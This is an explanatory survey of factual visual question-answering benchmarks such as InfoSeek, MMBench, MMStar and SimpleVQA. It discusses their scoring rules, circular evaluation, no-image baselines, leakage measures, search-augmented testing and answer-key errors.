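*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfoSeek. Its pictures come from nine image collections that earlier researchers had linked to Wikipedia. The collections cover landmarks, animals, food, aircraft and more.

Human annotators wrote one part of the dataset, which has 8,931 questions about 806 entities. For each entity, they saw photographs, a description of about 15 words and the section titles of its Wikipedia article, and wrote down what they wanted to know. They did not see the article's text, so they could not base a question on an answer they had just read. A second group then searched the article for the answers. Experts checked 200 of these answers and found that 95% were correct, so even a perfect model would probably lose about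 five points.

The other part, with 1.35 million examples, comes from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. For each of 300 relations, annotators wrote one or two question templates with a blank for the kind of thing and, where necessary, for the unit, as in "What is the length of this bird in centimetre?" Software filled the blanks from a copy of Wikidata dated October 2022. The researchers removed facts they could not find in the entity's Wikipedia article.

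Most of these examples are for training, so a model could memorise them and repeat them in the test. Chen and colleagues therefore report one score for entities that do not appear in the training set and another for entities that do, but with different questions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which lies closer to the lower one. PaLI-X, the best model that worked from memory, scored 20.8% on new entities and 23.5% on new questions, for an overall score of 22.1%.

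A model can answer questions about an entity without recognising it, even when that entity was held out of the training set. Before training on InfoSeek, BLIP2 gave the right country for Amberd, a site in Armenia, on 2 of 11 attempts. After training it was right on 10 of 11, although Amberd was not in the training set. Other places in Armenia were, so the model may have learned what such places look like. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect for little-known entities in general, where models could answer geographical questions from visual clues. A correct country or continent is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the building.

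### Scoring dates and numbers

InfoSeek uses a different scoring rule for each of three types of answer. A name or other phrase must exactly match one of the accepted versions. Questions in the Wikidata part have 4.5 accepted versions on average, such as "USA" and "U.S."

A date counts as correct if it is within one year of the reference answer, because sources often disagree about dates such as when a building was finished. This tolerance is sensible for a medieval church but generous for a company with a known founding date.

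For a quantity, the scorer accepts any single value within 10% of the reference, so if the reference is 10 cm, anything from 9 to 11 cm is correct. If a model gives a range, its overlap with the reference range must be at least half of the total span of the two. For example, "10 to 12 cm" fails because it overlaps the reference range of 9 to 11 cm by only 1 cm, and the two together span 3 cm.

How much these rules matter depends on which part of InfoSeek a paper reports. Questions with dates as answers make up 4.8% of the test questions from Wikidata, but 26.8% of those written by people. On new validation questions about known entities, PaLI-X scored 30.0% when the answer was a phrase and 7.7% when it was a date. A model can therefore do fairly well on the Wikidata part while getting nearly every date wrong. On the questions written by people, PaLI-X scored 10.8% overall, about half its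 result on the Wikidata part.

### InfoSeek compared with OK-VQA

To compare InfoSeek with OK-VQA, Chen and colleagues asked five adults to sort 500 random OK-VQA questions. The adults judged that they could answer 50.8% by looking at the image and 20% without it, and would need a web search for only 29.2%. Chen and colleagues report that 95.6% of InfoSeek questions need such outside knowledge.

A photograph of the Dominus Flevit Church in Jerusalem illustrates the difference between OK-VQA and InfoSeek. An OK-VQA question about it might be "What days might I most commonly go to this building?" Anyone who can tell that it is a church can answer "Sunday". The InfoSeek questions are who designed it (Antonio Barluzzi) and in what year (1955), and to answer them a model has to know which church it is.

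The 29.2% figure depends on what five people happened to know, but Jain and colleagues also found in their audit that lookup questions were a minority. PaLM, again without the images, scored 23.8% on OK-VQA and 5.6% on the human part of InfoSeek.

ViQuAE, a third dataset in the comparison, adds pictures to existing trivia questions. Although 95.2% of the questions require knowledge, many don't require the picture because their wording reveals the subject, as in "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?" PaLM scored 31.5% on ViQuAE without the pictures, while the best system that had them scored 22.1%.

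Training on the older datasets can make a model worse at specific facts. InstructBLIP is a version of BLIP2 with extra training on 26 datasets, including OK-VQA. Without further training, InstructBLIP scored 7.4% on the Wikidata part of InfoSeek, while BLIP2 scored 11.3%. When asked who designed a bridge, InstructBLIP replied "architect". Chen and colleagues suspect that it learned to give general answers from training on datasets that reward them.

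### What a correct answer shows once a model can search

A model with a search tool has to recognise the church, write a query that leads to the right page, and find the architect's name there, but it doesn't have to remember the name. If it succeeds at the first step on 70% of questions, at the second on 70% of those, and at the third on 90% of the questions that pass both, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 44%. A model that gets the same score from memory may have quite different strengths.

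InfoSeek shows how much accuracy with search depends on recognizing the entity in the image. In one system, CLIP picked the entity and a small language model read Wikipedia to find the answer. CLIP picked the right entity 22.2% of the time, and the system scored 18.2% on the human-written questions. When the researchers supplied the correct entity, the score rose to 45.6%.

MMSearch, an early test that allows search, has 300 questions, 171 of which include an image. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) argues that a reverse image search can reveal what such an image shows, after which the model needs only text. A good score then reflects the search engine's ability to recognise images as much as the model's.

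Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMMSearch-R1*, tested models on the same questions with and without search. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decide when to search the web, to search by text or by image, and to crop a picture before searching with it. They also tested other models using one image search followed by one text search for every question. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

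| Model and setting | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA | SimpleVQA | Dyn-VQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no search | 26.4 | 18.8 | 47.5 | 20.1 | 63.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fixed routine | 41.1 | 39.0 | 29.7 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 32.6 |
| DeepMMSearch-R1-7B, searches when it chooses | 47.5 | 52.3 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 67.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI's o3, no search | 48.2 | 49.2 | 53.1 | 41.7 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
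| OpenAI's o3, fixed routine | 50.3 | 49.2 | 35.7 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 50.6 |

On InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, the fixed routine raised the small Qwen model's scores by 15 to 20 points. On OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, it lowered scores sharply. Narayan and colleagues explain that models can answer most of those questions without search, so the retrieved pages mainly add noise. Their own model, which can choose when to search, did so for 87.7% of the questions in Dyn-VQA, a set with many complex and changing facts, but only 43.5% of those in OK-VQA. But the routine also lowered both models' scores by about 17 points on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions, so the routine itself must cause some of the losses.

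Search also hides differences in memory. Without search, o3 scored 22 points higher than the small Qwen model on InfoSeek and 30 points higher on Encyclopedic-VQA. With search, DeepMMSearch-R1, which was built from the same Qwen model, nearly matched o3's no-search score on InfoSeek and beat it on Encyclopedic-VQA. Its InfoSeek score is inflated because Narayan and colleagues built part of its training data from InfoSeek's training questions, but that does not explain the gain on Encyclopedic-VQA.

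### Pix2Fact: small details and facts on the web

In most InfoSeek pictures, the entity fills much of the frame. *Pix2Fact* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 1,000 photographs of streets, shops, markets and other busy scenes, averaging 21 million pixels each. Doctoral-level annotators wrote one question per photograph. The search term had to come from a small detail in the picture, and the answer had to be a fact that the picture cannot show. Each question took 35 to 40 minutes to write and check.

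One question asks which phone number to call with enquiries about the ship in the bottom right corner. The model has to find the ship, read the name "Silver Barracuda" on it, work out which company runs it, and look up that company's number.

The researchers ran each model on the whole photograph and on a close crop around the detail, with and without search. These are some of the scores.

| Model | Whole image | Whole image, search | Crop | Crop, search |
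|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 42.4% | 21.0% | 51.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.4% | 22.3% | 7.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.7% | 16.8% | 4.9% | 26.2% |
| Doubao 2.0 | 8.0% | 8.6% | 12.5% | 15.1% |

Across the nine models with search results, cropping added an average of 3.2 points without search and 10.8 points with it. This makes sense, because seeing a ship's name clearly helps little if the model cannot provide the phone number. A memory-only score on such questions can therefore hide a large improvement in visual perception.

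Gemini used Google's search engine, GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's web search tool, and the open models used a third service through software that the researchers wrote. The 25-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B in the last column is therefore a gap between two systems, each made up of a model and its search setup.

Jiang and colleagues also examined 152 cases by hand and discarded about 30 because of judge-model errors or faulty data. They discarded ten of 24 questions that every model had failed, which suggests that the questions that look hardest in a benchmark are also the most likely to be faulty.

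The paper attributes ten of 23 failed searches (43.5%) to badly written queries, nine (39.1%) to searches that did not return the needed information, and four (17.4%) to information that the model found but did not use properly. It concludes from these few cases that searching is a bigger problem than reasoning about the results. But in another group of 13 errors, which models made despite having both the crop and search, misused information was as common as failed retrieval.

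The categories also overlap. In one "query" failure, GPT-5.4 searched for the wrong organisation because it had mistaken the YWCA for the Wikimedia Foundation, which is a failure of recognition. The analysis of Claude Opus 4.7 is even harder to interpret, because it attributes most of that model's errors to searches that found nothing useful, although the experiment gave the model no search tool.

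Some answers counted as wrong were close to right. One model was asked for a shipping company's email address for business enquiries in Peru. It gave the correct address along with the one for customer service, and the strict judge rejected the reply. So Gemini 3.1 Pro probably found the right information somewhat more than 51.7% of the time.

### Answers that go out of date

Some Pix2Fact questions include a date ("As of April 17, 2026, how many of its subsidiaries had published sustainability reports"). Others ask for the price of the cheapest ticket on a tour bus or the opening hours of a flower shop without giving a date. If the ticket price changes, a model that finds the new price will be marked wrong.

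A model working from memory may instead give an outdated answer, one that was true when its training data ended. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses text-only questions about heads of government, team coaches and similar posts. It separates outdated answers from invented ones by comparing each wrong answer with a list of everyone who has held the post. The same check would work if a model were shown a photograph of a stadium and asked who coaches the home team.

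Question writers can keep some answers from going out of date. *MINED* (2025) tests changing facts with questions about what is true now, what was true during a given period, and what was true on a given date. Asking which club a pictured footballer played for on 1 March 2015, instead of which club they play for now, gives the question an answer that won't change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts text questions by how often their answers change, and a benchmark builder could use such labels to leave out the questions whose answers change most often.

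Fixed questions also get easier as models train on more recent data. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) points out that models can then answer more of an old search test from memory, so it stops measuring search. Several text-only benchmarks address this by updating their questions or answers. According to *OKBench* (2025), FreshQA keeps the same 600 or so questions and has people update the answers, while RealTime QA collects about 30 new questions a week from news quizzes. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) generates questions from recent edits to a knowledge source. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a planned yearly update that first removes every question most leading models can answer without the web.

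*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiveVQA, an image benchmark built from news stories, YouTube videos and scientific papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. Its simpler questions ask what or whom a picture shows, and the harder ones ask for facts about the event behind it. On the news pictures, GPT-4.1 answered 27.0% of the simpler questions correctly without search, 25.0% with text search and 42.0% with a tool that can also search by image. On the harder questions, the figures were 5.2%, 3.6% and 27.2%. Text search didn't help, most likely because a model that can't tell what a new picture shows can't write a useful search query.

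LiveVQA's pictures were new in 2025, but a model trained since then may have seen them. Researchers still use the set to test search. *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) did so in October 2026, and also used MMSearch, whose news questions cover May to August 2024. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) describes a source of newer facts. Its software went through the first seven months of 2026 in five-day steps, looking for facts that a reader can get only from an image, and stored each one with the date it was true. Anyone could rerun such a process for later months, although the paper uses the facts to build search tasks, not as a finished test.

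### Choosing between memory and search

A memory-only test suits a developer who wants to know what a model has learned, or how often it will make false statements when it does not search. No search engine affects the result, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly if the model is still available. The questions should be about facts settled well before the training data ends.

A test with search is closer to how people use many assistants, and it can cover recent and obscure facts that a model can't be expected to remember. It is harder to repeat because web pages and search rankings change, and a model might find a published copy of the benchmark's answers. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) reports no case of its search tools returning a reference answer word for word. That presumably refers to leaked answer keys, since any search that finds the right Wikipedia article for an InfoSeek question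 will also return the answer.

Even with search, a model can still guess the right answer by luck. MM-BrowseComp, a set of 224 difficult browsing questions, has a strict score to guard against this. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026) explains that a model gets credit only if it gives both the right answer and the evidence needed to reach it.

If the budget allows, evaluators learn the most by running the same questions from memory and with search, and then again with the entity's name and with the right page supplied, as Mensink and colleagues did. If they can only do a run with search, its score is hard to interpret later unless they report the search engine and the date of the run and keep a copy of the pages the model read.

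## Multiple-choice suites and whether the image is needed: MMBench and MMStar

MMBench and MMStar, unlike InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, are multiple-choice suites that test many abilities and combine the results into one score. Their developers tried to remove questions that a model can answer without the picture, but the remaining questions may not ask for facts about the world.

### MMBench and its twenty abilities

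*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) divides two broad abilities, perception and reasoning, into six groups, and those groups into 20 specific abilities, such as judging the style of a picture or predicting what will happen next. Version 1.1, from April 2024, has 3,217 questions with two to four options each, in English and in a Chinese translation.

The group sizes in this table are calculated from the accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues report, in the same way as for A-OKVQA's types of knowledge. They add up to 3,217.

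| Group | Abilities | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | style, scene, emotion, quality and topic of the whole image | 902 |
| Fine-grained perception, one object | location and number; attributes; celebrities, landmarks and well-known objects; written text | 720 |
| Fine-grained perception, several objects | spatial relationships; comparison of attributes; human actions | 446 |
| Attribute reasoning | physical properties; what an object is for; a person's occupation | 409 |
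| Relation reasoning | social, physical and natural relationships | 432 |
| Logical reasoning | charts, tables and code; what will happen next | 308 |

Nearly two-thirds of the questions test perception. The researchers wrote 10 to 20 sample questions for each ability, and student volunteers added more. About 80% of the material comes from the internet. The rest uses pictures from public datasets, including 179 from COCO and 156 from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The answers to 40% of the questions are public. For the other 60%, developers have to submit their model's answers to a server, which makes it harder to train on the answer key.

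### How many MMBench questions need a fact

Liu and colleagues name three abilities that require outside knowledge: recognising celebrities (along with landmarks and well-known objects), reasoning about physical properties, and understanding natural relationships such as predation. If the abilities within each group are about equal in size, these three have roughly 180, 136 and 144 questions, for a total of 460, or 14% of the benchmark. Every ability has at least 125 questions, so the true share must lie between 12% and 21%. At 14%, a model that improved by ten points on all three abilities would gain 1.4 points overall.

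The facts are also well known, judging by the paper's examples. One question shows Prince Harry and asks who he is, with David Beckham, Daniel Craig and Tom Hardy as the other options. It tests recognition and requires no further fact about him. A question on physical properties comes closer to a test of recall. It shows an object, evidently a diamond, and the right option describes it as the hardest natural substance on Earth. (SimpleVQA later took some of its items from MMBench.)

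The overall score can hide differences on these questions. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available LVLM, scored 74.3% on the test set, while the best model trained only on open data scored 72.3%. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4V and the other two leading commercial models were well ahead on tasks that need outside knowledge, and on charts and diagrams. They had no advantage on most other abilities.

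Refusals also affected GPT-4V's result. Of the questions it refused, 74% concerned celebrities, because OpenAI had instructed it not to identify real people. Answering every refused question correctly would have raised its overall score by only 1.9 points, but these refusals could lower its celebrity recognition score considerably.

### Circular evaluation

Liu and colleagues introduced circular evaluation to reduce the effect of lucky guesses and of models favouring a particular letter. Testers ask each question as many times as it has options, shifting the options by one place each time. The model gets credit only if it picks the right answer every time.

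In the paper's example, a picture shows four apples and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The model answers correctly when "4" is option A, D or B, but wrongly when it is option C, so it gets no credit.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. A model that guesses at random can expect 250 correct answers in a single pass. Under circular evaluation, it has to guess right in all four passes, which has a probability of (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, so it can expect credit for about four questions. A model that always chooses A is right in exactly one of the four passes, so it scores zero. With only two options, a random guesser still gets credit a quarter of the time.

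Removing lucky guesses also widens the gap between strong and weak models. Suppose one model knows 600 of the 1,000 answers, another knows 400, and both guess the rest. They would average 700 and 550 correct answers in a single pass, but about 602 and 402 under circular evaluation, so the gap grows from 150 questions to 200. Liu and colleagues found that the larger of two LLaVA-1.5 models led the smaller by 2.1 points in a single pass and by 4.7 points under circular evaluation. An older model, OpenFlamingo v2, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%.

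In *DatBench*, a cleaned collection of 33 vision-language datasets, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared single-pass and circular scoring on 27 models with up to about ten billion parameters. They report that models can score 20–30% in a single pass while their circular score stays near zero.

Circular evaluation penalises inconsistency as well as lucky guesses. GPT-4V scored 85.1% in a single pass on MMBench's public questions. If it had known some answers and guessed the rest among four options, it would have known about 80% of them. Its circular score was 74.3%, so it must also have changed some answers when the options moved, or refused to answer in one of the passes.

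Circular evaluation does not stop a model from using a reliable shortcut. A model that always picks the most famous name will pick the same name in every rotation. A system that compares each option with the picture and ignores the question, as CLIP did in the A-OKVQA experiment, will also pick the same option each time.

### Benchmarks that models can answer without the picture

*MMBench* also describes a filter for questions that do not need the picture. Liu and colleagues gave the questions without images to three language models, including GPT-4. When most of them answered a question correctly, a person checked it and removed it if the text gave the answer away. On the finished test set, GPT-4 scored 2.9% without images. This is encouraging, but a low score was to be expected from GPT-4 in particular, because its answers had helped determine which questions were removed.

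*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, applied the same test to six existing benchmarks. Two were general suites, SEED and an earlier version of MMBench. The others were ScienceQA; AI2D, which has questions about school science diagrams; MathVista, which has mathematics problems with pictures; and MMMU, which has 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023).

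The table shows accuracy in per cent. Gemini Pro, a language model, received only the text. GPT-4V was tested both with and without the images.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Gemini Pro, text only | GPT-4V, no image | GPT-4V, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 22.1 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 53.6 |
| MMBench | 0.0 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 69.6 |
| ScienceQA | 24.2 | 68.9 | 68.2 | 81.4 |
| AI2D | 23.8 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 75.3 |
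| SEED | 24.3 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 71.6 |
| MathVista | 17.9 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 44.7 |

Without the images, GPT-4V kept more than 80% of its score on MMMU, ScienceQA and AI2D, but only 40% on SEED and 25% on MMBench. The first three test subject knowledge, and the topic is often stated in the question, so a model that has learned the subject can answer from the text. The comparison makes MMBench look slightly better than it should, because random guessing scores close to zero under its circular evaluation but 24% on SEED.

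The researchers give two reasons why a question may not need its picture. Sometimes the question contains its own answer, as in "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Sometimes general knowledge is enough, as in "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which can be answered without the accompanying map.

They also counted the questions that at least six of eight large language models answered correctly from the text alone. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA and 46.2% of AI2D. Luck cannot explain these shares, since if eight models guessed independently among four options, at least six would be right on only about 0.4% of questions.

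A third explanation is contamination, which the paper calls leakage. Some questions clearly required the picture, yet most language models answered them correctly without it. Leakage is hard to prove for any single question, because a model may instead have used a hint in the options that people overlook.

### From 22,401 questions to 1,500

MMStar's developers pooled the questions of these six benchmarks, 22,401 in all, and gave them to the same eight language models without the pictures. They kept a question only if at most two of the eight models answered it correctly, which left 11,607.

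The filter thus removed 48% of the pool, but some of those questions may have needed their images, because models can guess correctly. If every question had needed its image and eight models had guessed independently among four options, at least three would have been right on about 32% of the questions, and the filter would have removed them. This is only a rough estimate, because real models do not guess independently and sometimes refuse to answer. Losing good questions at random does little harm when so many remain.

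Three experts then reviewed the remaining questions. They checked that each answer depended on the picture, and that most questions required advanced abilities. To obtain a range of difficulty, they used the results of 16 LVLMs, sorting questions into four levels by how many of these models had answered correctly. They selected 1,500 questions, with 250 for each of six capabilities:

- Coarse perception covers the style, scene and mood of an image.
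- Fine-grained perception covers attributes, celebrities, locations and counts.
- Instance reasoning covers the properties of particular objects and the relations between them.
- Logical reasoning covers diagrams, code, sequences and common sense.
- Science and technology covers natural science, engineering, geography and earth science.
- Mathematics covers calculation, geometry and statistics.

The filter seems to have worked on the models of the time. Random choice scores 24.6% on MMStar, and none of 22 language models scored above 26.4% without the pictures. Fourteen of these models had played no part in the filtering, which makes the result more convincing than GPT-4's 2.9% on MMBench. However, some models scored far below chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2%, which suggests that it often declined to answer, and a refusal makes a question look as if it needs the picture even when it doesn't.

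With the pictures, GPT-4V had the highest score in the paper, 57.1%. It scored 76.6% on coarse perception but 42.6% on science and technology, its weakest capability. These results are now old, and Qwen2-VL-7B, the small model that Park and colleagues used in their contamination experiment, scored 62% before they trained it on MMStar. Models answer each MMStar question once, so MMStar scores are not directly comparable with circular scores on MMBench.

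### Multi-modal gain and multi-modal leakage

The MMStar paper also proposes two measures that use three scores on the same benchmark. *S*ᵥ is the LVLM's score with the images, *S*wv is its score without them, and *S*ₜ is the score of the language model it was built from, before any training on images.

Multi-modal gain = *S*ᵥ − *S*wv

Multi-modal leakage = max(0, *S*wv − *S*ₜ)

The gain measures how much the pictures add to the score. The leakage measures how much better the model became at answering without pictures during its training on images and text. The researchers take this improvement as a sign that the training data included benchmark questions.

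Sphinx-X-MoE, an open LVLM built from the language model Mixtral, is an extreme case. On MMMU it scored 44.8% with the pictures and 43.6% without them, while Mixtral scored 25.7%. Its gain is 44.8 − 43.6 = 1.2 points, and its leakage is 43.6 − 25.7 = 17.9 points. The 44.8% score alone makes the model seem much better at reading college-level diagrams than it was.

Leakage can have more innocent causes, though. Training on images and text often includes practice with multiple-choice questions, so a model may learn to choose an option where the language model it was built on gave a vague reply or declined to answer. When the researchers gave Mixtral two solved examples first, its MMMU score rose from 25.7% to 35.1%. With the higher score as the baseline, Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage would be 8.5 points, less than half the original figure.

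GPT-4V's result on SEED shows the problem more clearly. GPT-4V scored 28.4% without the pictures and GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1%, so GPT-4V's leakage is 18.3 points. But random choice scores 24.3%, so GPT-4V was only about four points above chance, and most of the leakage reflects GPT-4 Turbo's failure to choose an option at all. Anyone calculating leakage should first check that the language model answered the questions.

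Across 16 LVLMs, MMStar had the lowest average leakage of the seven benchmarks, at 1.9 points, and an average gain of 20.0 points. MMBench had the largest average gain, 50.1 points, and MMMU the smallest, 5.8. The researchers suggest that MMBench resembles LVLM training data. Its near-zero score for random choice must also contribute to that gain, since a model without the picture earns almost nothing by guessing.

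A large gain does not show what kind of question the picture helps with. MMBench has the largest gain, although by the estimate above only about one in seven of its questions needs an outside fact.

### What the filter does to factual questions

A question can need the picture, a fact about the world, both or neither. "How many apples are there in the image?" needs only the picture, "What is the capital of Nebraska?" needs only a fact, and "Who designed this church?" needs both. MMStar's filter removes the question about Nebraska and keeps the other two, so a benchmark could pass the filter even if all its questions needed only the picture.

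The filter also removed the largest shares of questions from the sources that test the most subject knowledge. It must have removed at least 57% of the ScienceQA questions and 46% of the AI2D questions, because six or more of the eight models had answered each of them correctly. The developers then set the final proportions by hand. Factual questions make up a little over a fifth of the final set if they include every question on science and technology, attributes, and celebrities. This is a generous estimate, because colours and shapes count as attributes, and a diagram can contain the answer to a science question.

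The selection also affects which facts remain. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower might come with the question "In which city does this tower stand?" and the options Paris, Leeds, Toledo and Osaka. Language models would probably choose Paris without seeing the tower, so the filter would remove the question. It tends to remove facts whose answer is the most famous option. This makes guessing harder, but it also makes a score on the remaining questions a poor estimate of how much a model knows about well-known things.

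The question about Nebraska is still somewhat useful for measuring factual accuracy, because it tests recall. The MMStar paper suggests a better version: "What is the capital of the highlighted area in the image?" To answer it, a model has to recognise Nebraska on the map and then recall that its capital is Lincoln. The new wording makes the picture necessary, as "this animal" does in S3VQA. If testers also ask the original question without the image, they can see whether a model that fails the new version failed to recall the capital or misread the map.

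### Filters and newer models

A filter of this kind shows only that particular models could not answer the questions without the images at the time. As language models learn more, they can answer more questions from the text alone. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them small or inexpensive versions, on 18 benchmarks without the images. The models scored 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, about eight points higher on each than Gemini Pro in 2024. The increase is approximate because the prompts and models differ.

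*MMMU-Pro* (2024) had already found that language models could answer part of MMMU from the text alone, because some pictures were irrelevant and some options gave the answer away. It removed such questions to make a harder version with 1,730 questions. Less than two years later, Asadi and colleagues tested three leading models on that version without the pictures. Gemini 3 Pro got 44.6% right, GPT-5.1 47.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6%.

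Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left 428. On the full set, GPT-5.1 had scored 76.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.0%. On the reduced set, they scored 67.1% and 68.2%, a difference well within sampling error. The researchers warn against comparing these scores with those of models that were not used in the cleaning. The three models all failed the remaining questions without the picture, but a new model might be able to answer some of them from the text.

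MMStar seems to have aged better, at least with small models. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three of them on MMStar with and without the pictures. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same both times. On 164 of those 303, all three models were wrong both times, so the result does not mean that a fifth of MMStar can be answered from the text. Only 26 questions were answered correctly by all three models without the picture.

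Some ties also arise by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times and counted the ties again. The average was 17.0%, so the excess over chance was 3.2 percentage points. It was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), while coarse perception had none. Degtiarev and colleagues think this pattern fits models using knowledge instead of the picture, but they did not check the individual questions. If they are right, the remaining problem is concentrated in the part of MMStar that contains most of its factual questions.

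A benchmark can have a much lower no-image baseline. The models tested in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) correctly answered 40–69% of a new benchmark's basic questions with the image and only 5–9% without it.

### How to ask when the picture is missing

The wording of a no-image test affects its result. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on the same questions without pictures in two ways. In the first version they left the picture out without comment, and the model often behaved as if it could see one. In the second they told the model that there was no picture and asked it to guess. The model was less accurate in the second version on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in the first version in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

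The researchers conclude that the common test of asking models to guess without the picture underestimates how many questions can be answered without it. They argue that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had the picture, but answers more cautiously when told the picture is missing. The experiment shows the difference in accuracy more clearly than its cause.

Refusals create a similar difficulty. In the audit by Degtiarev and colleagues, GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer on 10.3% of MMStar questions with the picture and on 67.5% without it. A tester who counts all of these responses as wrong will report a low baseline that seems to show the questions need the picture but mostly reflects refusals. It is safer to remove the picture without telling the model, report how often the model refused to answer, and repeat the test with several models.

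### Wrong keys and easy questions

Joshi and colleagues looked for errors in existing benchmarks by using GPT-5.2 to check the questions that all 27 of their models had failed. Their copy of MMBench, which is larger than version 1.1, had 4,329 questions. All the models failed 152 of them, and GPT-5.2 rejected 107 of those as ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which is 2.5% of the benchmark. For MMMU-Pro, it rejected 420 of 1,730 questions, or 24.3%.

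These figures depend on the judge, which the researchers acknowledge may sometimes have mistaken specialised but valid reasoning for an error. They may also be too low, because the check could not find a wrong answer key if any of the 27 models matched it. Small models failed almost half of MMMU-Pro's questions, so the judge examined a much larger share of them, and the tenfold gap in the figures therefore doesn't measure how carefully the questions were written.

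In MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions (8.9%) on which every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. They rightly call these candidates for review, because when two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that the key is wrong. The rate was highest, at 14.4%, in fine-grained perception, which includes the celebrity questions. Anyone using those questions to test recognition should first check the keys by hand.

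Easy questions are another problem, since good and very good models both answer them correctly. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 LVLMs on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, which include MMMU and MMMU-Pro but neither MMBench nor MMStar. On 49.7% of the questions, average accuracy was above 90%. For 695 other questions, no model ever gave the correct answer, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of these were defective.

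In *DatBench*, Joshi and colleagues discarded 72% of their "general" category because models could answer the questions without the picture. That category combines MMBench and MMMU-Pro with VQA-v2, a much larger set of everyday questions such as "What color is the toilet?" VQA-v2 supplies about 97% of the questions, so readers can infer almost nothing about MMBench from the 72% figure.

Joshi and colleagues removed the options where possible and made models write their own answers. On AI2D, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. They kept the multiple-choice format for MMBench because many of its questions don't specify what kind of answer is expected. The question about the diamond, for instance, reads only "The object shown in this figure:" and can't be answered without the options.

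## Short questions with one checkable answer: SimpleVQA

SimpleVQA has no answer options. Its developers took questions from MMBench and four other datasets, rewrote them so that each had a single short answer, and added their own. They borrowed the rules for a good question from SimpleQA, a text-only benchmark.

### SimpleQA, the text-only predecessor

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question must have one answer that nobody can reasonably dispute and that will not change. Question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. They could not use a question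 whose answer changes over time, even if they added "as of 2023".

A second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. A third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4% of them. After checking the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty. In one case, two well-known websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

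The narrow format makes answers easy to check, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether a model that gives correct short answers also gets its facts right in a long text.

### From 8,360 candidates to 2,025 questions

SimpleVQA's developers started with five public datasets. Three are in English: MM-Vet (a small set of questions that combine several skills), MME (yes-or-no questions) and DynaMath (mathematics problems with pictures). Two are in Chinese: MMBench_CN (the translation of MMBench) and CCBench (questions about Chinese culture). The developers also collected pictures and facts through Google, Baidu and Wikipedia, and expert annotators wrote new questions about them.

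A comparison table in *SimpleVQA* lists all five source datasets as not testing factuality, so whether the new questions test it depended heavily on how GPT-4o rewrote the old ones. The developers included examples in their instructions to GPT-4o. In one from MME, a picture comes with the questions of whether the artwork is religious (yes) and whether it is a landscape (no). These become "What type does this artwork belong to?", with the answer "Religious". In an example from MMBench, the caption "Muffins cooling" becomes the question "What kind of pastry is shown in the image?"

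This kind of rewriting removes the answer options, but it does not turn a question about what a picture shows into one about a fact outside the picture. The first example also breaks the rule that a question should have only one answer, since someone could reasonably describe the type of an artwork as "oil painting" or "Baroque".

The rules for questions closely follow SimpleQA's, and the answers had to be available before September 2024. The instructions for the quality check rule out "On which continents are these animals mainly distributed?" because the answer may include several continents, and a question about someone's relationship to the current US president because the president will change. They also rule out any question that a model could answer without the picture.

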